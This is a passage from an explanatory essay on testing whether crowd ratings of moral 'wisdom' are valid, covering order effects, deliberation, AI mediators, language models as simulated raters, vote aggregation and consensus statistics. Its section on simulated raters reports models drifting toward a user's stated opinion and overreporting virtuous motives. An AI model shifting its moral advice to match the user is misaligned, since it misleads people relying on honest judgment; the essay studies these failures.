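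Keswani and colleagues found that some participants based their choices on fewer details as the sessions went on, a pattern that is harder to interpret. These participants might have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better, or they might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons. In a moral graph study, researchers could simply ask participants to explain each rating in a sentence.

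### Reflecting alone

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether careful thought removes the influence of irrelevant details, such as which question came first. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar towards a single person. In the other, someone either pushes a person into its path or drops them through a trapdoor.

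The order of the cases made a large difference. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it after the case of pushing someone. The share of people who rated the two cases the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when it came second.

Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers, even those who said they were experts on these problems or had held a stable opinion before the study, were no less affected than other academics.

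Reflection did change people's answers. Of those told to reflect, 39% rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But we can't assume that an answer is less biased because someone changed it after reflection. Raters in a moral graph study read three stories in a row, and their verdict on the third might depend on the first two. Shuffling the stories would stop this from consistently favouring one value, although each rater's answer could still depend on the order they saw.

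Reflection can also increase disagreement. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, had pairs of people play a game in which one player, the dictator, decided how much money each received. The dictator could give up their own money either to increase the other player's income or to destroy part of it. A generous dictator could therefore pursue a larger total or a more equal split. Before learning their roles, some participants had to say which choices were morally right. Those who became dictators were then 92% more willing to give up money, but their choices were 33% more polarized.

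Kurschilgen explains this with a model in which each choice is a compromise between money, fitting in with others, and a personal moral ideal. If these have weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and two people have ideals $x$ and $y$ but are otherwise alike, their choices differ by

$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma}\,|x-y|.$$

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, a quarter of their moral disagreement shows in what they do. If reflection raises the weight of the ideal from 1 to 3, half of it shows. Their ideals are as far apart as before, but their shared interest in money now hides less of the difference.

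Raters judging a stranger's story have no money at stake, but politeness towards the researchers could still lead people with different views to approve of the same story. If careful reflection reduced approval of curiosity from 70% to 55%, raters might be disagreeing more because they were reporting their views more honestly. Rawls did not assume that everyone would reach the same reflective equilibrium.

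### Discussing with others

Other people can supply facts and objections that a rater would not have thought of alone. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) ran experiments with live audiences of 3,288 and 582 people. Participants privately rated how acceptable four controversial actions were, including an abortion after 20 weeks, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were in each rating. They then discussed each case in groups of three for up to two minutes. Each group wrote down a shared rating if it could agree on one, and afterwards everyone rated the actions privately again.

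Groups agreed more often when their members had started closer together. They also agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and the others were not. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. A control group of 98 people rated the actions twice without discussion, which showed that random changes couldn't explain all the results. The people at the two extremes moved towards each other's original views in groups that reached agreement, but there was no sign of this in the other groups.

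The group's average rating became more extreme in 41% of debates and less extreme in 43%, so discussion did not make people more moderate overall. The result depended partly on who was in the group. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3, but the middle person is at 9. When the middle person has the most influence, reaching agreement moves the average towards 9, which is more extreme. The person who started at 0 might have reached a quite different rating in another group, even after hearing equally good arguments.

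Two minutes is little time to think about a question like abortion. Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, give people much longer. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, provide balanced briefing materials, arrange moderated discussions and sessions with experts, and then repeat the survey. In 2019, a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the policies that had divided them most. About a year later, participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote.

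This is evidence that discussion can have lasting effects, although a voting intention is very different from a judgment about wisdom. The control group received neither the briefings nor the discussions, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. People who learn new facts about immigration may change their minds without being influenced by other participants.

A language model can lead the discussion instead. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a model to read every group member's opinion and draft a statement the group might share. Participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. They report that the 5,734 participants often converged on a shared view. According to a summary from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing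 topics*, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after using the AI mediator, including in a citizens' assembly, but not after just sharing their opinions with each other.

Such convergence could come from understanding other people better or from reading a persuasive text. According to the Harvard summary, the model's statements represented the majority's position better than human-written ones did, but were not significantly better at including the minority's. So people in the minority might have moved because the majority's case was now clearer, which could be learning, or because they saw they were outnumbered. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay, says there has been relatively little research on how well language models support deliberation. No later test seems to have checked whether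 people keep the views they reach with this mediator.

### A story in place of a discussion

In the 2024 moral graph study, raters read a story instead of deliberating. They couldn't question the narrator, and nobody in the story argued for discipline. In a real discussion, another parent might have pointed out that a child can be interested in astronomy and still not do the maths homework.

Most participants said afterwards that they had learned about other people's values, and 75.2% agreed that they had gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. These answers suggest that people liked the process, but they are weak evidence of learning. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, some people who said they had changed their minds had given the same ratings throughout. A better measure would be whether participants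 could accurately describe an unfamiliar value, or whether their ratings changed after they encountered it.

### Telling learning from conformity

Raters may keep a rating after discussion because they considered the objections and found them weak or because they never listened, and they may change it because they learned something or because they gave in. We have already seen people change moral judgments just because others disagreed with them, so researchers need to separate these explanations.

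Researchers can test whether ratings last by recording them privately before a discussion, just after it and three months later. Suppose they ask people about the move from discipline to curiosity, then randomly assign some to groups of five where most of the others approve and some to groups of five where most of the others don't. A third set of people rate the story at the same three times without any discussion. The table shows invented results for people who said no at the start.

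| People who first said no | Say yes just after | Say yes three months later |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 20% | 20% |
| Most of the group said no | 30% | 30% |
| Most of the group said yes | 50% | 35% |

Without any discussion, 20% changed their answers, which measures ordinary inconsistency. In groups that mostly said no, another 10% changed to yes against the local majority, and did so just as often three months later, which conformity can't easily explain. In groups that mostly said yes, the figure was 20 points higher at first but only five points higher after three months. Most of that extra agreement was therefore temporary, as we would expect if people had been going along with the group.

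Researchers also need to look at people who first said yes. If 30% of them changed to no in groups that mostly approved, discussion would be making people switch in both directions, and the switches would not support curiosity. If only 20% did, the same share as without discussion, the arguments people heard would seem to favour curiosity.

A group with more supporters of curiosity will also produce more arguments for it, so the local majority's effect comes from arguments as well as social pressure. To help separate the two, researchers could give every group the same written list of reasons on both sides. They could also vary the length of the list independently of the group's make-up. If people change their ratings more when they read more reasons, but not when they have more opponents, they are probably responding to the reasons.

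To test whether people who never change their ratings have considered views or are stubborn, researchers could tell one random group a relevant fact, such as that the narrator lost interest in astronomy after a week, and another an irrelevant one, such as that the narrator's friend was called Tom. Someone with a considered view should rate curiosity lower after hearing the first fact but not the second, while a stubborn rater would ignore both.

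A misleading story told well can persuade people for a long time, so a lasting change doesn't prove wisdom. Some groups should therefore discuss the reversed story. If discussion led to equally lasting approval of the moves in both directions, it would be making people more receptive to whichever story they had read.

The experiment would be expensive because it needs many participants. Detecting the difference between 20% and 30% takes about 290 people in each condition who first said no, and more because group members influence each other. Many would also drop out. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five, even though the sessions were at most a few days apart. The people who return after three months may be those who cared most about the question, and they may also be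 the least likely to have changed their minds.

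## Language models as simulated raters

Many of the tests described so far need far more ratings than researchers could afford to collect. Comparing all 3,570 pairs of values in the 2024 moral graph, with 350 raters for each direction, would take about 2.5 million ratings, or 833,000 participants reading three stories each. Language models can produce ratings on roughly that scale. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten models. Klingefjord and colleagues already had GPT-4 write the transition stories, and researchers might also use a model to rate them.

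Researchers could use such a simulated rater as a judge that reads every story and gives one verdict, hoping it is less attached to its own values than a parent who has lived by discipline for twenty years. Or they could use it as a stand-in for many people, by describing a different person in each prompt (a 45-year-old Baptist mother of three, say) and asking how that person would answer. A good stand-in would make the same mistakes as the person it represents, including the common ones that a good judge would avoid. Evidence that a model matches people therefore supports using it as a stand-in, but does little to show whether it is a good judge.

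### Agreement with people's moral ratings

The idea became popular partly because Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. But the scenarios ranged from kind acts to serious violence, and any rater who can tell these apart will get a high correlation. Choosing between curiosity and discipline is harder, because both are decent values.

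In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in 30 of these scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, the average rating from Americans rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings of the original and changed versions correlated at only 0.54, because people noticed the difference. The correlation was 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for Centaur, a model trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments.

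These models are old, and some of the new sentences were bizarre, such as one about an elderly mosquito, so today's models might do much better. The test is still worth repeating because reversing a transition is a similar change, which keeps the same two cards and much of the vocabulary but gives the opposite meaning. A model that responds mainly to the vocabulary would rate both directions similarly.

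Recent models differ from people in a subtler way. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. They had simulated respondents rate the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale and compared the ratings with those of two human samples. They tested Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four Claude models rated the doctor's desire to help others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and the desire to harm others 0.08 to 1.71 points lower.

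The gap was larger when nobody suggested any motives. In a similar story about an insurance company, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's. After the researchers added a sentence about a grudge, 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers did, so the model could recognise malice when given a cue.

Wu and Shi also trained simple detectors to read motives from Gemma's internal activity. The signal for malice was as weak there as in the ratings, so the model did not seem to be detecting malice and underreporting it out of politeness. The ratings for duty and concern for others, however, were higher than the internal signal. Researchers might correct those high ratings by calibrating them against human answers, but calibration can't make up for the model's failure to detect malice.

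A human rater judging a transition story may wonder whether the narrator gave up discipline because it was tiring and found a flattering reason afterwards. If a simulated rater considers this possibility only when the story mentions it, it will probably approve of too many transitions, especially those whose narrators sound sincere.

### How simulated crowds lose variety

A simulated public can have roughly the right averages and still be far too uniform. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 Baltimore-area residents. Each prompt contained a real person's demographic details and answers to 258 survey questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions from the next year's survey. The researchers registered its answers before that survey began, so it can't have memorised the results.

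The simulation ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But its answers varied less than real ones, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulation, 85% of residents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% in reality. Every simulated resident answered "never" to the question about cycling. The simulation was better at ranking questions about behaviour (0.85) than questions about attitudes (0.63), and wisdom ratings are closer to attitudes.

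Bunching in simulated answers harms minorities most. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites findings that models flatten the groups they simulate or turn them into caricatures. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that the opinions models express reflect a narrow part of the population, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that models fit some demographic groups better than others. A simulated Baptist mother might therefore give the stereotypical Baptist answer about discipline, even though real Baptist mothers disagree with each other about it.

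One cause is the text that models learn from. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) repeats a warning that this text comes from a highly selected pool of people who write in public, and contains only what they chose to say. Parents who live by discipline but never write about it, for example, contribute nothing to it. Because a model learns to predict the next word, views that appear often in the text become likely answers.

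Training on preferences can then enlarge a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that favours curiosity and 40% prefer one that favours discipline. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula scores the curiosity reply higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Developers commonly train a model to earn high scores, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from its original behaviour. If the original model gave the two replies equally often, the best possible solution gives the curiosity reply odds of

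$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so a 60% majority among raters becomes 98% of the model's replies. Real training may stop well short of this solution, but it still shifts replies toward the majority's answer, and a persona in the prompt has to counteract that shift.

Researchers can measure the loss of variety by having people and simulated raters score the same transitions from 1 to 7, then comparing the variance within each group. A seven-point scale is better than yes or no because the variance of yes-or-no answers depends only on the share who say yes. Comparing the variance of the whole sample can hide the loss, as in this invented example with equal numbers of religious and non-religious parents.

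| | People | Simulated raters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, religious parents | 4 | 3 |
| Mean score, non-religious parents | 5 | 6 |
| Variance within each group | 2.00 | 0 |
| Variance between the groups | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| **Total variance** | **2.25** | **2.25** |

The totals are identical, even though every simulated religious parent gives the same score. The simulation removes the disagreement among religious parents and exaggerates the difference between them and everyone else.

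Researchers could restore the variance by making the model's choice of words more random, but this would add noise rather than differences of opinion. They should also check whether the answers correlate as people's do, for example whether parents who value obedience also tend to reject the move to curiosity. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* reports that such correlations are hard to reproduce with simulated publics.

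### Biases that can pass for wisdom judgments

People who habitually say yes inflate approval of every story, and models show similar biases with more varied causes. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A consistent rater who answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?" Huang also changed which option came first and replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. Together, these changes distinguished a bias towards a particular word from a bias towards an option's position or towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

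Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on the ordinary yes-or-no comparison. Most of this was towards the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest was towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased on the same comparison (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposal. The proposal in every transition story is that someone became wiser, so Luna might approve of many of these stories because of this bias, and the usual check of flipping the question would not reveal it.

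More reasoning often weakened these pulls but didn't remove them. Luna's fell from 0.42 to 0.22, and Claude Opus 5 had only small pulls at its maximum reasoning setting. It worked better to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have another model classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. For wisdom ratings, researchers could ask "What, if anything, did this person learn or lose?" and classify the reply.

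A model may also adopt the opinion of the person it is talking to. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas. When the user stated a view at the start, the final advice from GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved towards it by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale, and by as much as 75% in individual cases. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant drift. Remarks about the weather had no effect on any of the models, so the drift was not a response to just any new information.

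These average shifts are small, but they matter for close comparisons. A transition story is also written in the first person, so a model might treat the narrator's satisfaction as the user's opinion. Researchers could test this by rewriting some stories in the third person.

Tennant and colleagues found a larger effect of order. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed the models' recommendations in 13% to 22% of cases. The models tended to favour the later argument, although on average they did so only when the two arguments came in separate messages. Simulated raters should therefore get the story and both cards in a single message, with the cards in random order.

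Even an identical prompt can give different results a few days later. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, another version of the runaway-boxcar dilemma. The same version of the model answered yes 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time nine days later. Most of the other answers on the second date were refusals or gave no clear verdict. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible" instead of "Should I pull the lever?", the model answered yes 99% of the time. Someone using only the original wording could have mistaken the model's caution about giving advice for a moral objection.

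Researchers might also ask a model to check that two stories are equally well written, which requires it to judge the writing separately from the conduct described. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 68 sentences that varied independently in morality and grammar. People's ratings of the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29.

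In closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano, moral ratings were not tied to grammar in this way, but in some of these models they were tied to price. Cho and colleagues placed cheap or expensive objects, such as watches, in the background of good and bad deeds. GPT-5.4 nano's estimates of the objects' value correlated at 0.46 with its moral ratings of the deeds.

The confusion ran in only one direction. Gemma 3's moral ratings correlated at 0.98 with people's and hardly depended on grammar, so the study gives no reason to think that spelling mistakes would make a value seem less wise. But a model that rates curiosity above discipline might also rate the curiosity story as better written. Researchers who used it to match the two stories for quality could then polish the discipline story until it was actually the better written of the two.

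### Cycles in models' choices

A language model used to rank values should at least rank them consistently. Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4, all with reasoning switched off. They repeatedly asked each model which of two wrongs was worse, covering every pairing of seven moral principles such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. They did this at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. The model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets (60%). The model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time for every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

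Changing which wrong came first altered the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. A developer who saw only the pooled rankings would miss this instability. Models that reason before answering might do better, but we can't tell from these tests.

Older work on models judging written answers found that cycles are most common in close comparisons. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo generally became less consistent as the competing answers came closer in quality, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was worse throughout. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise judgments more accurate but also more cyclic, so fewer cycles don't always mean better judgments.

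### The surprisingly popular vote among models

If single models are unreliable, researchers could combine several. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried the surprisingly popular vote on models and found that it did worse than a majority vote. They calculated how often each pair of models agreed across many questions and used this to predict the other models' votes from each model's answer, instead of asking the models to predict each other's answers.

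Their example has four models and two possible answers. Two of the models are always right and the other two guess. If both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied. Because the reliable models always agree, the calculation predicts 2.33 votes for the right answer. The right answer gets only 2, which makes the wrong answer surprisingly popular.

The inverse rule uses the prediction that would have resulted if every model had given the opposite answer. That prediction is 1.67 votes for the right answer, which wins because it received 2. Over all the ways the guessers could vote, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight, and the surprisingly popular vote is right three times in four.

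When a question has two possible answers, both rules are weighted votes. The inverse rule gives a model extra weight for agreeing with the other models across many questions, and the surprisingly popular vote subtracts the same amount. In the example, a model that guesses has a weight of 1 under both rules, while a reliable model has a weight of 1.33 under the inverse rule and 0.67 under the surprisingly popular vote. If models are usually right and make independent mistakes, the models that agree most with the others are the most accurate, and the surprisingly popular vote gives them the least weight.

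Ai and colleagues also simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, on 10,000 questions with two answers each. The surprisingly popular vote was right 79.9% of the time, the majority vote 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%, about the same as the best single model. The inverse rule's lead over the majority vote was smaller with real models, including GPT-4o. On questions about which of two replies people would prefer, the inverse rule scored 73.3% and the majority vote 72.2%.

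All these questions had answer keys, and none was about wisdom. The result also doesn't refute the original rule for people, because that rule detects a misconception about a particular question, such as the belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Average rates of agreement between models can't reveal a misconception of that kind. A fairer test would ask each model how many others will approve of a given story, although the models may have too little independent experience for a minority of them to know something the rest don't.

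The inverse rule is poorly suited to moral values because models can agree for reasons other than accuracy. If three models learned from similar text that curiosity is better than discipline, they will agree often, and the rule will give them more weight and a fourth model trained on different sources less. On especially difficult factual questions, where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer, the inverse rule was right only 18.7% of the time, and the majority vote 17.2%.

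### Uses that are defensible and uses that need people

Simulated raters are most useful before any person has read a story. A model could read a thousand draft stories in both directions and flag those it approves of either way, those that leave out a step, and those whose rating changes when someone rewords a sentence. Mistakes at this stage do little harm, because people will still rate the stories that remain. Schröder and colleagues reject simulated participants but accept models for pilot testing. Bafna and colleagues recommend models for screening questions.

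Researchers can also use models to search for possible cycles, because a model could compare every pair of values. They should keep only the cycles that appear with the cards in either order, under several wordings and in more than one family of models. They should then ask people to compare the three values in each cycle, because a cycle in a model's answers is no evidence that people's judgments form one.

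If a model screens out every transition it rates as unconvincing, values that rarely appear in its training text may be lost before people can defend them. Researchers should therefore also show people some transitions that the model hasn't screened. With 6,000 human ratings, for example, they could collect 100 ratings each for 40 transitions that the model selected and 20 drawn at random. If people approve of the random ones about as often as the selected ones, the screening has added little.

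The ratings that decide an arrow should come from people. A model can't give up a value the way a parent can, so its approval can't replace that of a parent who has lived by discipline and now thinks curiosity wiser. Simulating such a parent doesn't help, because the simulation is least accurate about disagreement within a group. People also need to supply the predictions for a surprisingly popular vote, since those should reflect what raters believe about each other.

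Using a model as the final judge would also make the moral graph circular. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 conducted the interviews, helped merge the cards and wrote the stories, so human ratings were the main check on its influence. People in a later study by Dillion and colleagues rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's, but they may have been responding to its fluent prose, so the result doesn't establish that it would be a good judge. If a model both wrote and rated the transitions, a company that trained its next model on the graph would mostly be teaching it the first model's opinions.

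## Checking wisdom ratings when there is no answer key

Nobody can mark a wisdom rating right or wrong, whether it comes from a parent or a language model. Psychologists have the same problem with qualities such as anxiety, which they infer from what people do and say. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a quality a construct and proposes a way to test a measure of it when researchers have no criterion they fully trust. A measure has construct validity to the extent that its scores vary because of the construct.

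In their example, a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and psychiatric patients with anxiety should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate with career aims. No single result is conclusive, but together they can make one explanation much more plausible than the other.

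Researchers need to state these predictions clearly enough for the results to contradict them. Cronbach and Meehl complained that many psychologists had instead offered elaborate rationalisation of their tests "as if it were validation". Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the habit has lasted and that the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

### Agreement with other measures of wisdom, and differences from liking

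A measure of wisdom should give similar results when researchers ask about wisdom in different ways, and different results from measures of other qualities. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend testing both requirements together by measuring several qualities with several methods.

A rating or test can fail to measure the trait it is named for. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores on a word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the children's ratings of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected general impressions of a classmate more than separate traits. In another case, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, no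 higher than they correlated with a test of ordinary mental alertness. There was little evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Wisdom ratings could fail in the same way if raters use "wiser" to mean "nicer". To test this, researchers could ask raters which value in each of many pairs is wiser, which one people like more and which one is more common. One group would answer after reading stories in both directions, and another after seeing only the cards. The table shows invented correlations between the two groups' average answers.

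| | Wiser (cards) | More liked (cards) | More common (cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wiser (stories)** | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **More liked (stories)** | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| **More common (stories)** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

These results would be encouraging, because answers about wisdom agree with each other across methods (0.60) better than they agree with answers about liking or commonness (0.35). If those lower correlations were also 0.60, asking about wisdom would tell us nothing we couldn't learn by asking what people like. Campbell and Fiske would also compare the 0.60 with the correlation between wisdom and liking when the same raters answer both questions after reading stories. If that correlation were 0.80, the method of asking would be affecting the answers more than the quality being measured does.

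Wisdom ratings can be valid even if they correlate with how well liked or common a value is. Wise values may well be pleasant to live by, and some may have spread because they are wise.

### Estimating raters' skill from their agreement

Some statistical methods estimate, without an answer key, how much each rater knows. The best known in anthropology is cultural consensus theory. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares it to working out the answers to a test while grading the people who took it.

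Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assume that every question has one correct answer for everybody, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose rater $i$ knows the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $D_i$ and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. Two raters then give the same answer with probability

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1 + D_i D_j}{2}.$$

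Researchers can observe how often each pair of raters agrees, so with at least three raters they can solve for everyone's $D$. They then give more weight to the answers of raters with a high $D$.

This method works well on general knowledge. When 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions, its estimates of their knowledge correlated at 0.93 with their real scores. It also recovered the right answer to every question but one. Most students thought that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, so the method gave that answer. Romney and colleagues write that "we can never guard against such errors completely."

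Errors that raters share are the main concern for wisdom ratings. Suppose five people rate ten transitions from one value to another. Four of them say yes when the new value is the more common one and no otherwise. The fifth, Mia, has lived by all the values involved, and we assume she is right every time. The popular answer is right for seven of the transitions, so Mia disagrees with the other four people on the remaining three.

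The four always agree with each other, which gives each of them a $D$ of 1. Mia agrees with them 70% of the time, which gives her a $D$ of 0.4. The method has swapped their scores, because Mia knows every answer and should score 1, while the four are right 70% of the time and should each score 0.4.

A second rater like Mia would expose part of the problem. The two would agree on all ten transitions, but under the model, people with scores of 0.4 should agree only 58% of the time. Romney and colleagues would conclude that the raters don't share a single set of answers and that the method doesn't apply. This warning is useful, but it doesn't show which group is right.

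Medical researchers and computer scientists often use a related model from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). It estimates separately how often each rater wrongly says yes and how often they wrongly say no. A common way to fit the model starts by treating the majority's answers as the truth and estimating each rater's error rates from them. It then uses those error rates to re-estimate the truth, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

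Suppose the majority approves of six of the ten transitions, and Mia rejects two of those six and approves of one of the other four. The model gives her an error rate of 33% on the first group and 25% on the second, and gives everyone else error rates of zero. The crowd's answers therefore don't change, and the process stops.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the model assumes raters' mistakes are independent once we know the right answer. Four people who share three mistakes violate this assumption. The model can't detect the violation in this example because it treats whatever best explains the raters' agreement as the truth, and here that is popularity. Assuming that raters are better than chance doesn't help either. The software described in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) starts by assuming that raters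 are right about 60% of the time. Mia's four companions are right more often than that and still outvote her when they are wrong.

Dawid and Skene's model is more useful against habitual yes-saying, because a rater who approves of everything correctly rates every real gain in wisdom and misrates everything else. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which three raters judged each item and their errors depended on its true category. The model recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. The model would need many more than three ratings from each person, however.

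*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) drops the assumption that the consensus is correct. Like the surprisingly popular vote, its model uses raters' predictions of each other's answers, but can also estimate each person's expertise across several questions. It could give Mia a high score if the other four overestimated how many people would agree with them. But McCoy and Prelec tested it on subjects such as art prices and skin lesions, where they could look up the answers.

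Consensus methods are best suited to questions that a community settles by agreement. Romney and colleagues discuss a study in which an anthropologist walked Aguaruna informants through gardens in Peru and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. People who agreed more with others probably knew more, because the correct name for a plant is the one the community uses. Statistics can't establish whether the value a community prefers is also the wiser one, which is a philosophical question.

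### People who have lived by both values

Researchers could also compare the ratings with experts' judgments, but they would first have to decide who the experts are. For the move from discipline to curiosity, they might ask child psychologists, teachers or parents whose children have grown up. If they chose experts whose values seemed wise, they would be relying on the judgment they wanted to test.

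Deciding how much weight to give experts is also difficult. Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* describes three doctors choosing between two treatments. Two junior doctors are each right 70% of the time, and a specialist is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best rule gives each doctor a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the doctor is right. The junior doctors get 0.85 each and the specialist gets 1.73, so the specialist's choice should stand even if both junior doctors disagree. But if the specialist were right 84% of the time, the specialist's weight would fall to 1.66, and the two junior doctors should prevail if they both disagreed with the specialist. A hospital can estimate these probabilities from what happened to earlier patients, but there are no such records for wisdom.

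Experts' judgments are therefore better used as another imperfect measure than as an answer key. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about psychiatrists' ratings of personality, which may be no more valid than the test they are supposed to check. A test can even become more trustworthy than its original standard. People first accepted intelligence tests because the scores matched teachers' opinions of their pupils, but psychologists later trusted a high score even when several teachers disagreed with it.

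Klingefjord and colleagues argue that choosing experts in advance prevents people from recognising new expertise. The participants they treated as experts had had or considered an abortion. These participants knew what facing the decision is like, but may have approached it with only one of the values being compared. To judge from experience the move from discipline to curiosity, a parent needs to have lived by both.

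Most people who change their values will think the change was an improvement, so researchers should recruit people who changed in each direction. Suppose 120 parents moved from discipline to curiosity and 85% of them think curiosity is wiser, while 80 parents moved the other way and 30% of them think curiosity is wiser. Pooling all the parents gives 63% for curiosity, but this partly reflects how many people made each change. Weighting the two groups equally gives 57.5%. If ordinary raters' preferences matched these equally weighted figures across many pairs of values, that would be good evidence that they can judge a change they have not made themselves.

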